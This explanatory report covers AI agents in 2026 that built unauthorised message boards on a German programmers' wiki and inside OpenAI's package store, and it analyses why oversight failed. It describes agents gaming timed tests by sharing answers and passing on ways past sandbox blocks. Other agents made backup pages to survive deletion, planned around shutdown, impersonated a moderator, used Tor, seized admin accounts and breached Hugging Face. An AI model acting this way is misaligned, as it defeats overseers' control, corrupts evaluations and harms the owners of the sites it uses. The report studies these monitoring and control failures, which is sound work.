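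There may be no clear line between autonomous and human-directed posting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners give their agents much more freedom than others. An owner could write "you are the prophet of a lobster religion, recruit followers" and then leave the agent alone for a week. The agent would post on schedule and choose every word, and Li's method would class it as autonomous, but the religion would be the owner's idea.

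Verification also doesn't reliably show whether a poster is an agent or a person. In February Moltbook began asking posters to solve a garbled arithmetic puzzle that a language model can read much faster than a person. But a person can pass by giving the puzzle to a model, and *When Agents Talk* documents people who got around the site's verification to run large spam campaigns.

Other evidence that people drove much of the viral material is stronger than the percentages, because it doesn't depend on timing alone. Li traced six viral themes to their earliest posts and found none that began with a clearly autonomous account. One theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Wiz showed that a person could post as an agent with a single command. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking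 about Moltbook* reported that many of the most popular posts about the site on X were fake, and that several about agents wanting to talk privately appeared to be advertising commercial services. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced some famous screenshots to marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that had never existed. Platformer still concluded from the volume of posts that bots probably wrote much of Moltbook.

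### Many readers, one site

Most of what appeared on Moltbook was recorded, open to anyone and read by somebody, but readers varied in what they could do about it. Wiz contacted the site on the evening of 31 January, and the last security hole was closed a little over three hours later because Wiz knew exactly what was wrong and who could fix it. Academic researchers were reading to describe the site, often weeks later. They found passwords, access keys and instructions for attacks in public posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that this material stayed up without moderation.

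Moltbook is also a poor guide to what agents write when they need something from each other. Its agents had instructions to be sociable and no task that depended on a reply. Whoever prompted them, they were writing on a site that had invited people to watch. By contrast, when an agent leaves a note in a shared folder because it needs a file, both it and the agent reading the note have a practical reason to communicate.

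Moltbook drew attention because it was publicized. It billed itself as the front page of the agent internet, and by May 2026 researchers studying how agents talk to one another could start with a public interface, ready-made datasets and more than a dozen papers. Nothing similar would have pointed them to an old German wiki, where agents would soon leave thousands of posts for one another without telling anyone.

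## The German wiki where agents posted in public (May to July 2026)

DseWiki, short for DeutschesSoftwareEntwicklerWiki, is a site for German-speaking programmers. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts it and provides its software. It had grown to 2,640 pages since 2001. Anyone could edit it, but by 2026 hardly anyone did. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that AI agents created about 4,584 pages in the spring and early summer of that year.

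Most of what outsiders know comes from Von Arx and colleagues, who found the posts in late August and published their report on 4 September. They used the wiki's public visitor logs and its public edit history, which preserves most deleted text. They didn't have the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they inferred the task from what the agents told one another.

### The timed lookup task

The agents had to look up figures on statistics websites, such as wages from US census data or education indicators from the OECD. The questions came in series, usually of five. In one example that Von Arx and colleagues reconstructed, the agents believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, followed by a break of 43 and a half minutes. During the break they could think, search the internet and run experiments, but nobody had told them what the next question would be. They then had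 to answer it quickly. Cornelißen found time limits of 65, 56, 30, 17, 14 and 13 seconds in the posts.

Seventeen seconds is very little time to open a statistics site, find the right table and read off a number. Later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so an agent that had already seen the questions could post them in order with its answers. An agent still on its break could then read the list and have the next answer ready before the question arrived.

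On 16 June, an agent signing itself GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 wrote a post that began "URGENT #3 CONFIRMED: Nevada". It mentioned a 17-second deadline, gave the answer as 20,369 and listed the questions in the order they had come (Georgia, Arkansas, Nevada). Another agent, AgentProbeAssistantX2027, then reported that it had received the Nevada question with a 30-second timer and had "answered 20,369 instantly". Neither post shows whether 20,369 was correct, so the second agent may have copied a mistake.

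Cornelißen calls the repeated questions a design flaw and the real trigger for the affair. They explain why agents shared answers, but probably not why agents first went to the wiki, because the earliest posts were lists of links that would have helped with new questions too.

The task matters because AI companies have often blamed agents' misbehaviour on cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can attack things. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the wiki episode as probably a test of hacking ability. Questions about wages and schooling don't fit that description. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that the findings suggest such behaviour may not be confined to security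 tests.

### From lists of links to a message board

The first trace dates from 11 May, when an agent tried to edit a public test wiki. The agents had read-only access to the web but found a way around this limit, and on 24 May they made their first successful posts on DseWiki. These posts were all lists of outside links useful for their tasks.

A moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The agents carried on, and they edited the wiki on 26 of the 30 days to 22 June.

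Activity jumped on 16 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the following week, an average of more than one a minute. They also began to address each other directly, asking for answers, pooling results and passing on ways around their restrictions. They replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone restored it.

Over the whole period, the agents made up about 3,700 different names to sign their posts with. About half of the names, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26, suggested a link to OpenAI. The number of names is a poor guide to the number of agents, since one agent could use a new name for each post and several could choose the same name. In three posts, agents described themselves as a swarm.

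The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours according to Business Today (2026). At the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. On 19 June one agent worked out that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. It posted a notice saying so and added, "If this page vanishes, try", followed by the name of a backup page, which began with ZZZ.

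The clearest example of agents sharing a way around OpenAI's restrictions came the next day. One task required an OECD education figure to two decimal places. The file the agents could download didn't contain it, and the sandbox blocked the kind of request that would have fetched it. An agent posted a method for getting past the block, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed to have used it successfully.

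Published totals differ. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts across all the wikis it covers, from 11 May to 2 July. Seetharaman and Satter counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gave roughly 17,000 for the same site. The researchers' downloadable data is smaller, with 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them from DseWiki, and it isn't clear why. On any of these counts, most of the writing happened in the week after 16 June.

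### The stop on 22 June

Visitors from internet addresses connected with OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped editing on 22 June. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited the wiki, and 30% of all the activity that Von Arx and colleagues attribute to people at the company took place that day. The agents returned only once, on 1 and 2 July, for a short burst of edits on a different topic. The moderator was still cleaning up in late July.

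Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI discovered the message board and shut the activity down. The timing makes this likely but doesn't prove it. The agents had been posting almost every day for a month and stopped the day after the first visit, but the run may have been due to end that day anyway. The July edits also show that whatever happened on 22 June did not stop every agent for good. Those edits could have come from a separate run that nobody had thought to restrict.

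It is also hard to say who at OpenAI knew, because the 33 internet addresses could belong to more or fewer than 33 people. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which on 4 September more likely meant July or August than June. Both accounts could be right if engineers looked at the wiki in June and the news took time to reach executives. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", but Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that its statement left out what the company had known and when.

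Other inferences in the report are better supported, including that the agents belonged to OpenAI. At first, the evidence for this was circumstantial. Anybody can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI's addresses made the link much more convincing, and Ars Technica reported that OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own.

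We can only infer that OpenAI did not want the agents to write on the wiki, but the inference is safe. "It seems extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this," Von Arx told Seetharaman and Satter. OpenAI has said that in most of its training and evaluation settings, agents are meant to stay isolated from one another. If agents can copy answers, their scores no longer measure how well they look things up, which is presumably what OpenAI wanted to know.

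Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. Knowing this would help answer Willison's question of how so many separate agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. The model may have been in training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If agents that used the wiki scored well, later versions of the model might have been inclined to go there from the start. That explanation would fail if OpenAI was only testing a finished model, because a model doesn't learn from a test. The agents' chains of thought might provide the answer.

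### Were the agents hiding?

If the agents hid their messages well enough, nobody could have caught them just by reading. Their behavior seems to support this possibility: they wrote where they had no permission to, some made backup copies when the moderator deleted pages, and some posed as moderators.

Writing where it was forbidden was not in itself concealment, because an agent can break a rule openly. These agents wrote in English, on pages with a public history, often under names that pointed to their developer. They also took over the front page nine times, which was about the most visible thing they could have done on a wiki.

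The backup pages are more contested. They seem to be attempts to persist, though Nolan presents them as agents trying to conceal themselves from the people limiting their communications. The ZZZ page was likely to survive the clean-up for longer, but the agent announced the page's name in a notice that the moderator could read as easily as any agent. Some agents also set up signals to discover when OpenAI would terminate them, and discussed how to preserve their communications after a shutdown. It is worrying that agents planned around their own shutdown, but here too they were trying to keep something going, not to hide it.

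CPO Magazine describes an agent using a name that looked almost identical to a real moderator's, and suggests that the agents may have expected someone to find and remove them. Posing as a moderator is a form of concealment, since it could have misled the site's staff or a visitor about who was writing, even though it didn't hide the text. The purpose of the disguise is unclear from the posts.

Messages about avoiding detection are also evidence of concealment. According to Seetharaman and Satter, agents discussed how to mask their behaviour and use tools such as Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. Von Arx and colleagues found that some agents did use Tor. These agents may have wanted to avoid being traced, or may only have wanted a connection that worked when another was blocked. Either way, Tor would have made it harder for the host to tell whose agents they were. But other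 agents were signing their posts with OpenAI's name, and the discussion of how to avoid detection was itself on a public page.

The agents also tried and failed to gain greater access by exploiting weaknesses in the wiki's software. Olejnik called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description. The attempt was neither hiding nor simple persistence, although greater access might have allowed the agents to do more of both.

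Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who read some of the messages, compared them to "the operation of some sort of underground network". The comparison fits the agents' determination better than their secrecy. In the surviving posts, some agents disguised who they were or where they were connecting from, but the messages were mostly in plain view.

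That conclusion is tentative because the posts came from a large number of agents, and what a few of them did is weak evidence about the rest. The posts are also a biased sample, because an agent that hid its messages successfully would not appear in it. In September, Byrd told Fortune that newer findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report, and that the agents had "tried a variety of venues." So they may have settled on DseWiki because it accepted their posts rather than because it was a good place to hide.

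How much the episode should worry people also depends on the agents' motives. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, argues that agents that invent their own ways of communicating can more easily develop goals their developers never intended. Nearly everything known about the wiki posts concerns the task OpenAI had set or obstacles to it. The agents cheated in order to do well at that task. The posts therefore show that agents can build a channel that would serve other goals, but there is little sign that these agents had such goals.

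### Who could have noticed, and when

#### The moderator

From 2 June, the wiki met the first three of the four conditions for oversight. It recorded the posts, and its moderator had access to them and was reading at least some. The fourth condition, that someone understands a message and acts on it, was harder to meet. In early June the posts were lists of links, and it was reasonable to treat them as spam. After 16 June they were full of deadlines, answers and references to agents, and a careful reader could have seen that they weren't ordinary spam. Reuters could not reach DseWiki's operator, so it isn't known whether anyone running the wiki recognised this at the time.

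The moderator had no way to stop the agents at their source, and deleting pages one at a time could not work when the agents created four for each one removed. Closing the wiki to anonymous edits probably would have worked, at least on that site. Leitner did this on 4 September, the day the report came out, ending about 25 years of open editing. A notice on the front page said that AI agents had been heavily active on the wiki in recent months and that anyone who wanted to edit would now have to ask him for a password.

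Somebody at the wiki could also have written to OpenAI, whose name was on thousands of posts. That is a lot to expect of a volunteer on a nearly dead website, who would have had to work out that the company's agents had escaped their restrictions and then find the right person to tell. OpenAI was in a better position to make contact, but Leitner told Reuters that it had not done so as of 9 September. He did not blame the AI, which he said was only doing what it had been created to do.

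#### A passer-by

For anyone else, the first two conditions held almost completely. The edit history was open and kept most of what the moderator deleted. The third condition failed because so few people came across the wiki. People had edited DseWiki about 20 times in ten years, and someone with a programming question in 2026 had no reason to look there.

The moderator noticed the activity before late August, and OpenAI probably did too, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reported that it went undetected until then. The general public does seem to have been unaware of it. The researchers found the posts in late August only because they were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

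A visitor in late May would have seen links on an abandoned site and moved on. In the third week of June, a visitor would have found hundreds of new pages a day, signed by self-described agents, that explained how to beat a timed test. The posts were not in code, though a visitor would have needed some explanation to understand them. That visitor could not have stopped anything directly but could have alerted OpenAI or a journalist.

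#### OpenAI

OpenAI had more to read than anyone else because, besides the public wiki, it had the agents' transcripts and chains of thought. These should have contained the attempts to write to the wiki, starting with the first on 11 May. Willison infers from the posts that the agents' web traffic also passed through a filter that OpenAI controlled. If so, the company could have seen its agents making thousands of requests to a German programmers' wiki when they were supposed to be looking up American wages.

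The first sign that anyone at OpenAI had read the wiki came on 21 June, 41 days after the first attempted edit and 28 days after the first successful one. If Von Arx and colleagues' account of the stop is right, OpenAI then took about a day to understand the problem and end most of it. This case strongly supports the claim that reading can prevent a failure of oversight, because the activity fell to almost nothing after someone with the power to intervene looked at an open record. If the same people had looked a week earlier and reacted as quickly, they would have prevented most of the posts and spared the moderator most of the work.

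Before 16 June, however, the wiki held mostly lists of links, and an employee who found them might have reached the same conclusion as the moderator. The transcripts would have revealed more, since an agent that finds a way around a restriction often reasons about it in writing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a monitor was checking these runs, or whether it raised an alarm that somebody dismissed.

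On 27 June, the day after the 33 addresses visited the wiki, OpenAI's responders traced an alert about unusual network activity to evaluations and decided not to stop the run. It isn't publicly known whether they had heard about the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues think the wiki's agents were probably a different swarm from the one that left messages in OpenAI's package store.

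## The message board inside OpenAI's package store (May to July 2026)

While some of OpenAI's agents were posting on the German wiki, others were leaving notes for one another on an internal server that the company's staff ran. Employees recognised at least twice that agents were using the server as a message board, but the agents kept using it, with one short interruption, until 20 July.

### From a missing file to a board

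Programmers build software partly from ready-made pieces called packages, which they usually download from public collections on the internet. A package store is a company's own copy of such collections. OpenAI used Artifactory, a commercial package store made by JFrog, so that agents in sandboxes could install packages without contacting the internet themselves. The agents' shared credentials let them save files there as well as download them.

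The first file that OpenAI knows an agent saved there dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to make the package store fetch the documents, but accidentally saved a file in the process.

On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and reasoned, "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no." It then saved a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents exploring the store began to find notes like this one, and over time they added requests and replies, creating a message board that none of them had planned. By 26 May agents had found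 a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the notes.

OpenAI thinks the habit came from training. Some models learned to collaborate through OpenAI's official tool, and seem to have done the same on tasks where they didn't have it. Typically, an agent would save a note somewhere shared, often just as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find it, infer that other agents were there, and start to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In a review of one training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

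The existence of the May and June notes may therefore have done more harm than the information in them. The model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face was in training while the board was running, so it could have learned that such boards existed and were useful.

### The July board

OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, which wiped the board, but agents had a new one by 8 July. Most of what outsiders know about the new board comes from Wijk and colleagues, the reviewers from METR and Redwood Research.

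The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to extract a hidden string, called a flag. One agent, later known as PHASEONE10841, had concluded that the flaw in its task could not reveal the flag. It had also noticed that it could create directories in the store and that many other agents were using it. So it created a directory called zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. In the name, the agent identified its task, said that nothing in the program used the faulty output, and asked for ideas.

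The "zz" put the message at the top of the list because the agents' usual tool showed names in reverse alphabetical order. There are two plausible explanations for where the prefix came from. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agent copied it from something it had seen in the store called "zzhacked". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, traces it to the German wiki, where an agent had given a backup page a name beginning with ZZZ.

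Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's servers and copy private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

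An employee who listed the directories would probably have realised within minutes that agents were breaking the rule against communicating, which was reason enough to investigate. Working out what the agents were planning would have been harder. The messages were in clipped English full of task numbers and technical shorthand, and Wijk and colleagues found them difficult to interpret without a lot of context. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit into directory names, rather than messages. The reviewers could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, most of which were compressed archives. A few agents also began signing messages cryptographically, but only to prove who had written them.

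### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task in this group was more than forty times as likely to be discussed there as one outside it.

A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the share of tasks that OpenAI's models had failed to solve. The models may have obtained some flags by another route, or the estimate may be too high.

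It also isn't clear how much of the link is due to the tasks being impossible and how much to agents spending longer on them. An agent with a feasible task can finish and stop, while one that is stuck keeps trying, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were able to work. Under either explanation, someone with time to read only a few transcripts could have started with agents still working on tasks no model had ever solved.

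All this effort was also unnecessary. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this imaginary grader.

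### Four occasions when people saw something

The store kept the agents' messages, and OpenAI's staff could open it, so the first two conditions for oversight were met throughout. Oversight failed at reading the messages and at understanding and acting on them.

#### Late May

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The third condition therefore held, at least in part, only two weeks after the first request for a file, but the fourth condition failed. OpenAI has not said which team this was, how much of the board it read or whom it told. The team might have seen one agent's note in a package store as a curiosity, and the unexpected internet access as a mistake in the settings.

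OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a companion post published the same day, it writes that they "should have".

#### 27 June

The scanning that led responders to the message board a month later was a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. The responders also recognised that agents were using the store to reach other parts of the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff let the run continue anyway.

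OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A likely one is that the agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards deliberately switched off. In a hacking test, scanning a network can look like a sign that the test is working, though it would be alarming almost anywhere else.

The fourth condition failed again, and the third may have failed too. The day before the alert, agents had given themselves administrator accounts on the store, and over the following week they shared commands and credentials on the board. The first discovery of such an account that OpenAI mentions was on 5 July, so responders seem to have identified the board on 27 June without reading much of it. More reading might have changed the decision, so this episode is weaker evidence against the value of reading than it first appears.

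Stopping the run alone would not have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to new runs, which started on 7 July, and they built their board from scratch. To prevent it, someone at OpenAI would have had to conclude that agents would talk through any store they shared, and then separate the agents. OpenAI had two weeks to do this before the first break-in at Hugging Face.

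#### 4 and 5 July

The agents made so many requests that the store stopped working late on 4 July. An alert went off on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control of the store. They took the store offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

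This was a fast and fairly thorough response to a break-in, but the leaders in charge of it didn't know about the message board, even though their colleagues had identified one eight days earlier. The third condition failed for these leaders. Their team had access to the whole store and searched it for signs of intrusion, but the messages seem not to have reached anyone who could see why they mattered. The fourth condition failed for the company as a whole, because what some employees knew didn't reach the people making the decisions.

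Accounts differ on whether OpenAI removed the board on purpose. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reported that the company cleared the board, patched the flaw and believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI has since described the clearing as a side effect of rebuilding the store. The later account fits better with OpenAI's leaders not knowing the board existed. It would also explain why nobody seems to have checked whether the agents had started another one.

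#### 19 July

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the new board for about eleven days. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and learned that the two companies had probably been investigating the same incident. They also disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had been using for messages.

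The four conditions were not all met until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The third was not met from 8 to 19 July, when the agents planned and carried out most of the activity that OpenAI later had to reconstruct.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from side effects of the agents' actions (a network scan, an overloaded server and odd account activity), not from reading the messages. If the agents had disturbed the server and the network less, they could have kept talking for longer.

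### What the monitors covered

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI explains in its technical report that this monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads.

The May case is less clear, because OpenAI was monitoring many of its main training runs, and the first notes came from training runs. If monitors covered those runs, they either missed the notes or raised alarms that led to no action. If they didn't, the runs fell into the same gap in coverage as in July. OpenAI has not said which of these happened.

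At least two OpenAI employees seem to have warned of such a gap. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on emails the newspaper had seen. Months before the incident, the employees told top executives they feared that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no new security measures followed.

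Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, blames greed and wants OpenAI's management replaced. The excerpt doesn't show which tests the emails concerned or what the executives thought the risks were, so it isn't enough to establish whether greed was the motive. But if the account is right, executives had heard that nobody was watching properly and chose to go ahead, so part of the inattention was deliberate.

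### A claim made in hindsight

OpenAI estimates that its late-August monitoring system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, mainly because the agents were so blunt in their reasoning that a monitor would not have needed to detect anything subtle. On finding the board, one wrote, "Whoa! Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents." Even agents that refused to join in left evidence, including one that called what it saw "clearly infrastructure hacking."

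There was also plenty of time to catch the agents. The main board's first message appeared at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers a little over two days later. To give more than a day's warning, the monitor needed to catch only one of the agents on the board within about the first thirty hours. After six hours, 76 had posted.

But for its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' recall, meaning the share of real cases they catch, on exactly the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It's hard to tell how much of this improvement went into the system behind the claim. If a good deal did, the system was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to catch. The result is still some evidence about whether today's system would catch a repeat of July, but much weaker evidence about whether it would catch agents that find a different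 channel. It also doesn't show what OpenAI's monitors would have caught in July if the company had switched them on for these tests.

OpenAI has not published how many false alarms the system would have raised. That number matters a lot on a hacking test, where thousands of agents reason about breaking into software because that is their task. A system that alerted staff to every one of these agents would also have caught the message board, but staff would soon have started ignoring the alerts.

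An alarm also has to lead to action, but the one on 27 June did not stop the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after the most serious alarms unless they can quickly establish that the alarm is false, and the claim depends on that rule as much as on the monitor.

A better test would use the monitors as they stood on 7 July. OpenAI could run them on the transcripts from the attack, mixed with transcripts from ordinary hacking tests, and report every alarm. It could then show the alarms to staff who didn't know which ones came from the attack and ask what they would do. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that monitoring would have produced a warning in time, but not that OpenAI would necessarily have acted on it.

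### What the outside review could check

The review by METR and Redwood Research is the main independent evidence about the July board, and it is strong on some points. To check that their data was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

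However, OpenAI chose the review's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions were about the agents' behaviour. The reviewers were not asked to examine the notes from May, the agents' later actions inside OpenAI, the company's safeguards or its investigation. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. So the account of the four sightings and the claim that today's monitors would have caught the attack both rest on OpenAI's word.

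In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) describes three successive groups of agents that summer and points out that the review covered only the second group's attack on Hugging Face. Patel considers the third group's takeover of part of OpenAI even more concerning. Patel also calls the groups secret, which is a better description of what OpenAI's leaders knew than of how the agents operated, since other employees had seen the board twice.

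The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they revised their findings substantially as they received more data. For instance, they first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They could not question the model that drove the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published review and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the reviewers paraphrased others. They say they agreed with OpenAI on how to describe any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

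Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent had passed off a malicious change as harmless. The reviewers saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying but weren't confident that they would have detected it.

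Mowshowitz has criticised both what the review left out and what OpenAI itself published. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI already knew about the agents on the German wiki and kept them out of the review. Somebody at the company very probably knew by late June, but it is less certain that the people who agreed the review's scope on 29 July knew. Several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that these models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May, but such boards were outside the review's remit.

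The other criticism, made in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that OpenAI's technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. OpenAI's companion post and the outside review supply some of the models' reasoning, but nothing supplies the employees'. The public can read what PHASEONE10841 was thinking when it asked for help, but not why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June.

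## How outsiders found the agents' traces (August to October 2026)

The notes in OpenAI's package store became public only because OpenAI wrote a report and gave reviewers access. Outsiders didn't need the company's permission to look for traces its agents had left on other people's websites. Between late August and early October 2026, a few researchers and volunteers found likely traces on about two dozen more sites, as well as failed attempts to break into government sites.

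### Working out where agents could write

Von Arx's research group, the Nightingale Collective, found the German wiki without any inside information. The attack on Hugging Face had been public since July, so the group had good reason to think that OpenAI's agents might be active elsewhere. Its members reasoned about which kinds of old website an agent might be able to use, then checked sites like that.

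Knowing how a developer stops agents from writing to the web makes the agents' traces easier to find. A browser normally sends one kind of request to fetch a page and another kind to submit a change. A developer who allows only the first kind lets agents read but not write, at least in theory. However, some older wikis will save an edit in response to the first kind. Modern sites seldom work this way, so there are far fewer places to check. Wikis also tend to publish a list of recent edits, and thousands of new posts stand out on a nearly abandoned site.

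### Searching for the agents' own words

On 4 September the group published the posts for anyone to download, which made a more direct search possible. Within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was sharing sites the report hadn't mentioned. According to Axios, Wiedermann-Möller had given the posts to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. For example, one page on the German wiki was titled DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5, a name unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance.

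This method finds only agents that write like the ones already known, so it would miss agents that had a different task or signed their posts with ordinary names.

Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat platform Discord. Within about a week of the report, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts. One site was a wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008 for an advanced chemistry class. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another. Investigators also listed the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, a hobbyist site about text-editing software and wikis about brain-teasing games.

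Researchers found more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites from agents working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also appear to have used link shorteners run by the University of Toronto and Vanderbilt University. A link shortener stores a long web address, which can include any text the user chooses, and gives out a short one.

Some agents did more than leave messages. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that agents had searched the web for exposed API keys, the passcodes that let a program use an online service. They had used other people's keys to get figures from an FBI crime statistics site. One key came from an obscure page on GitHub, where programmers share code. The researchers stressed that the agents had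 got around a limit on automated access but had not entered a private FBI database.

### How many sites?

In a follow-up story for Reuters on 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups. All those they spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed sites, but their totals differed, as did those in other reports that week:

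| Source of the count | Sites |
|---|---|
| DeGraff | At least 10 |
| Sites added to the Nightingale report, according to Axios | 10 |
| Nolan | At least 12 |
| Swarmchasers, according to Axios | At least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 |
| Von Arx's tally of credible finds | 23 |

These figures don't really conflict, because the researchers had added ten sites to their published report, while Von Arx's tally included every find her group considered credible. Investigators may also have counted differently. The six affected wikis that Leitner hosts, including the German one, could count as one site or six. Some accounts list the text-editing site among the new finds, but SiliconANGLE lists it among those in the original report.

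The extra sites add little to the total number of posts. The German wiki accounts for most of the roughly 18,000 posts in the original report, and the later finds with published counts add between 100 and 200. Even if all 23 sites in the largest tally held 100 posts each, the total would rise by about 13%.

The agreement among the six sets of investigators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them started with the same posts from the German wiki and looked for matches. They would therefore tend to find the same sites and make the same mistakes. Reuters could not verify each claim. Von Arx said of the full extent, "We have no idea how much is out there."

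### Attempts on government websites

Satter and Seetharaman described the message boards as closer to spam than to hacking. Two weeks later, researchers led by the AI research organisation Transluce published evidence of more serious activity in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026). Agents had been using urlquery, a security service that opens a web address on a user's behalf and reports what happened, to reach pages that their own restrictions blocked. The team studied urlquery's public records and collected about 30,000 scans, dating from November 2025 to September 2026, that might have come from agents.

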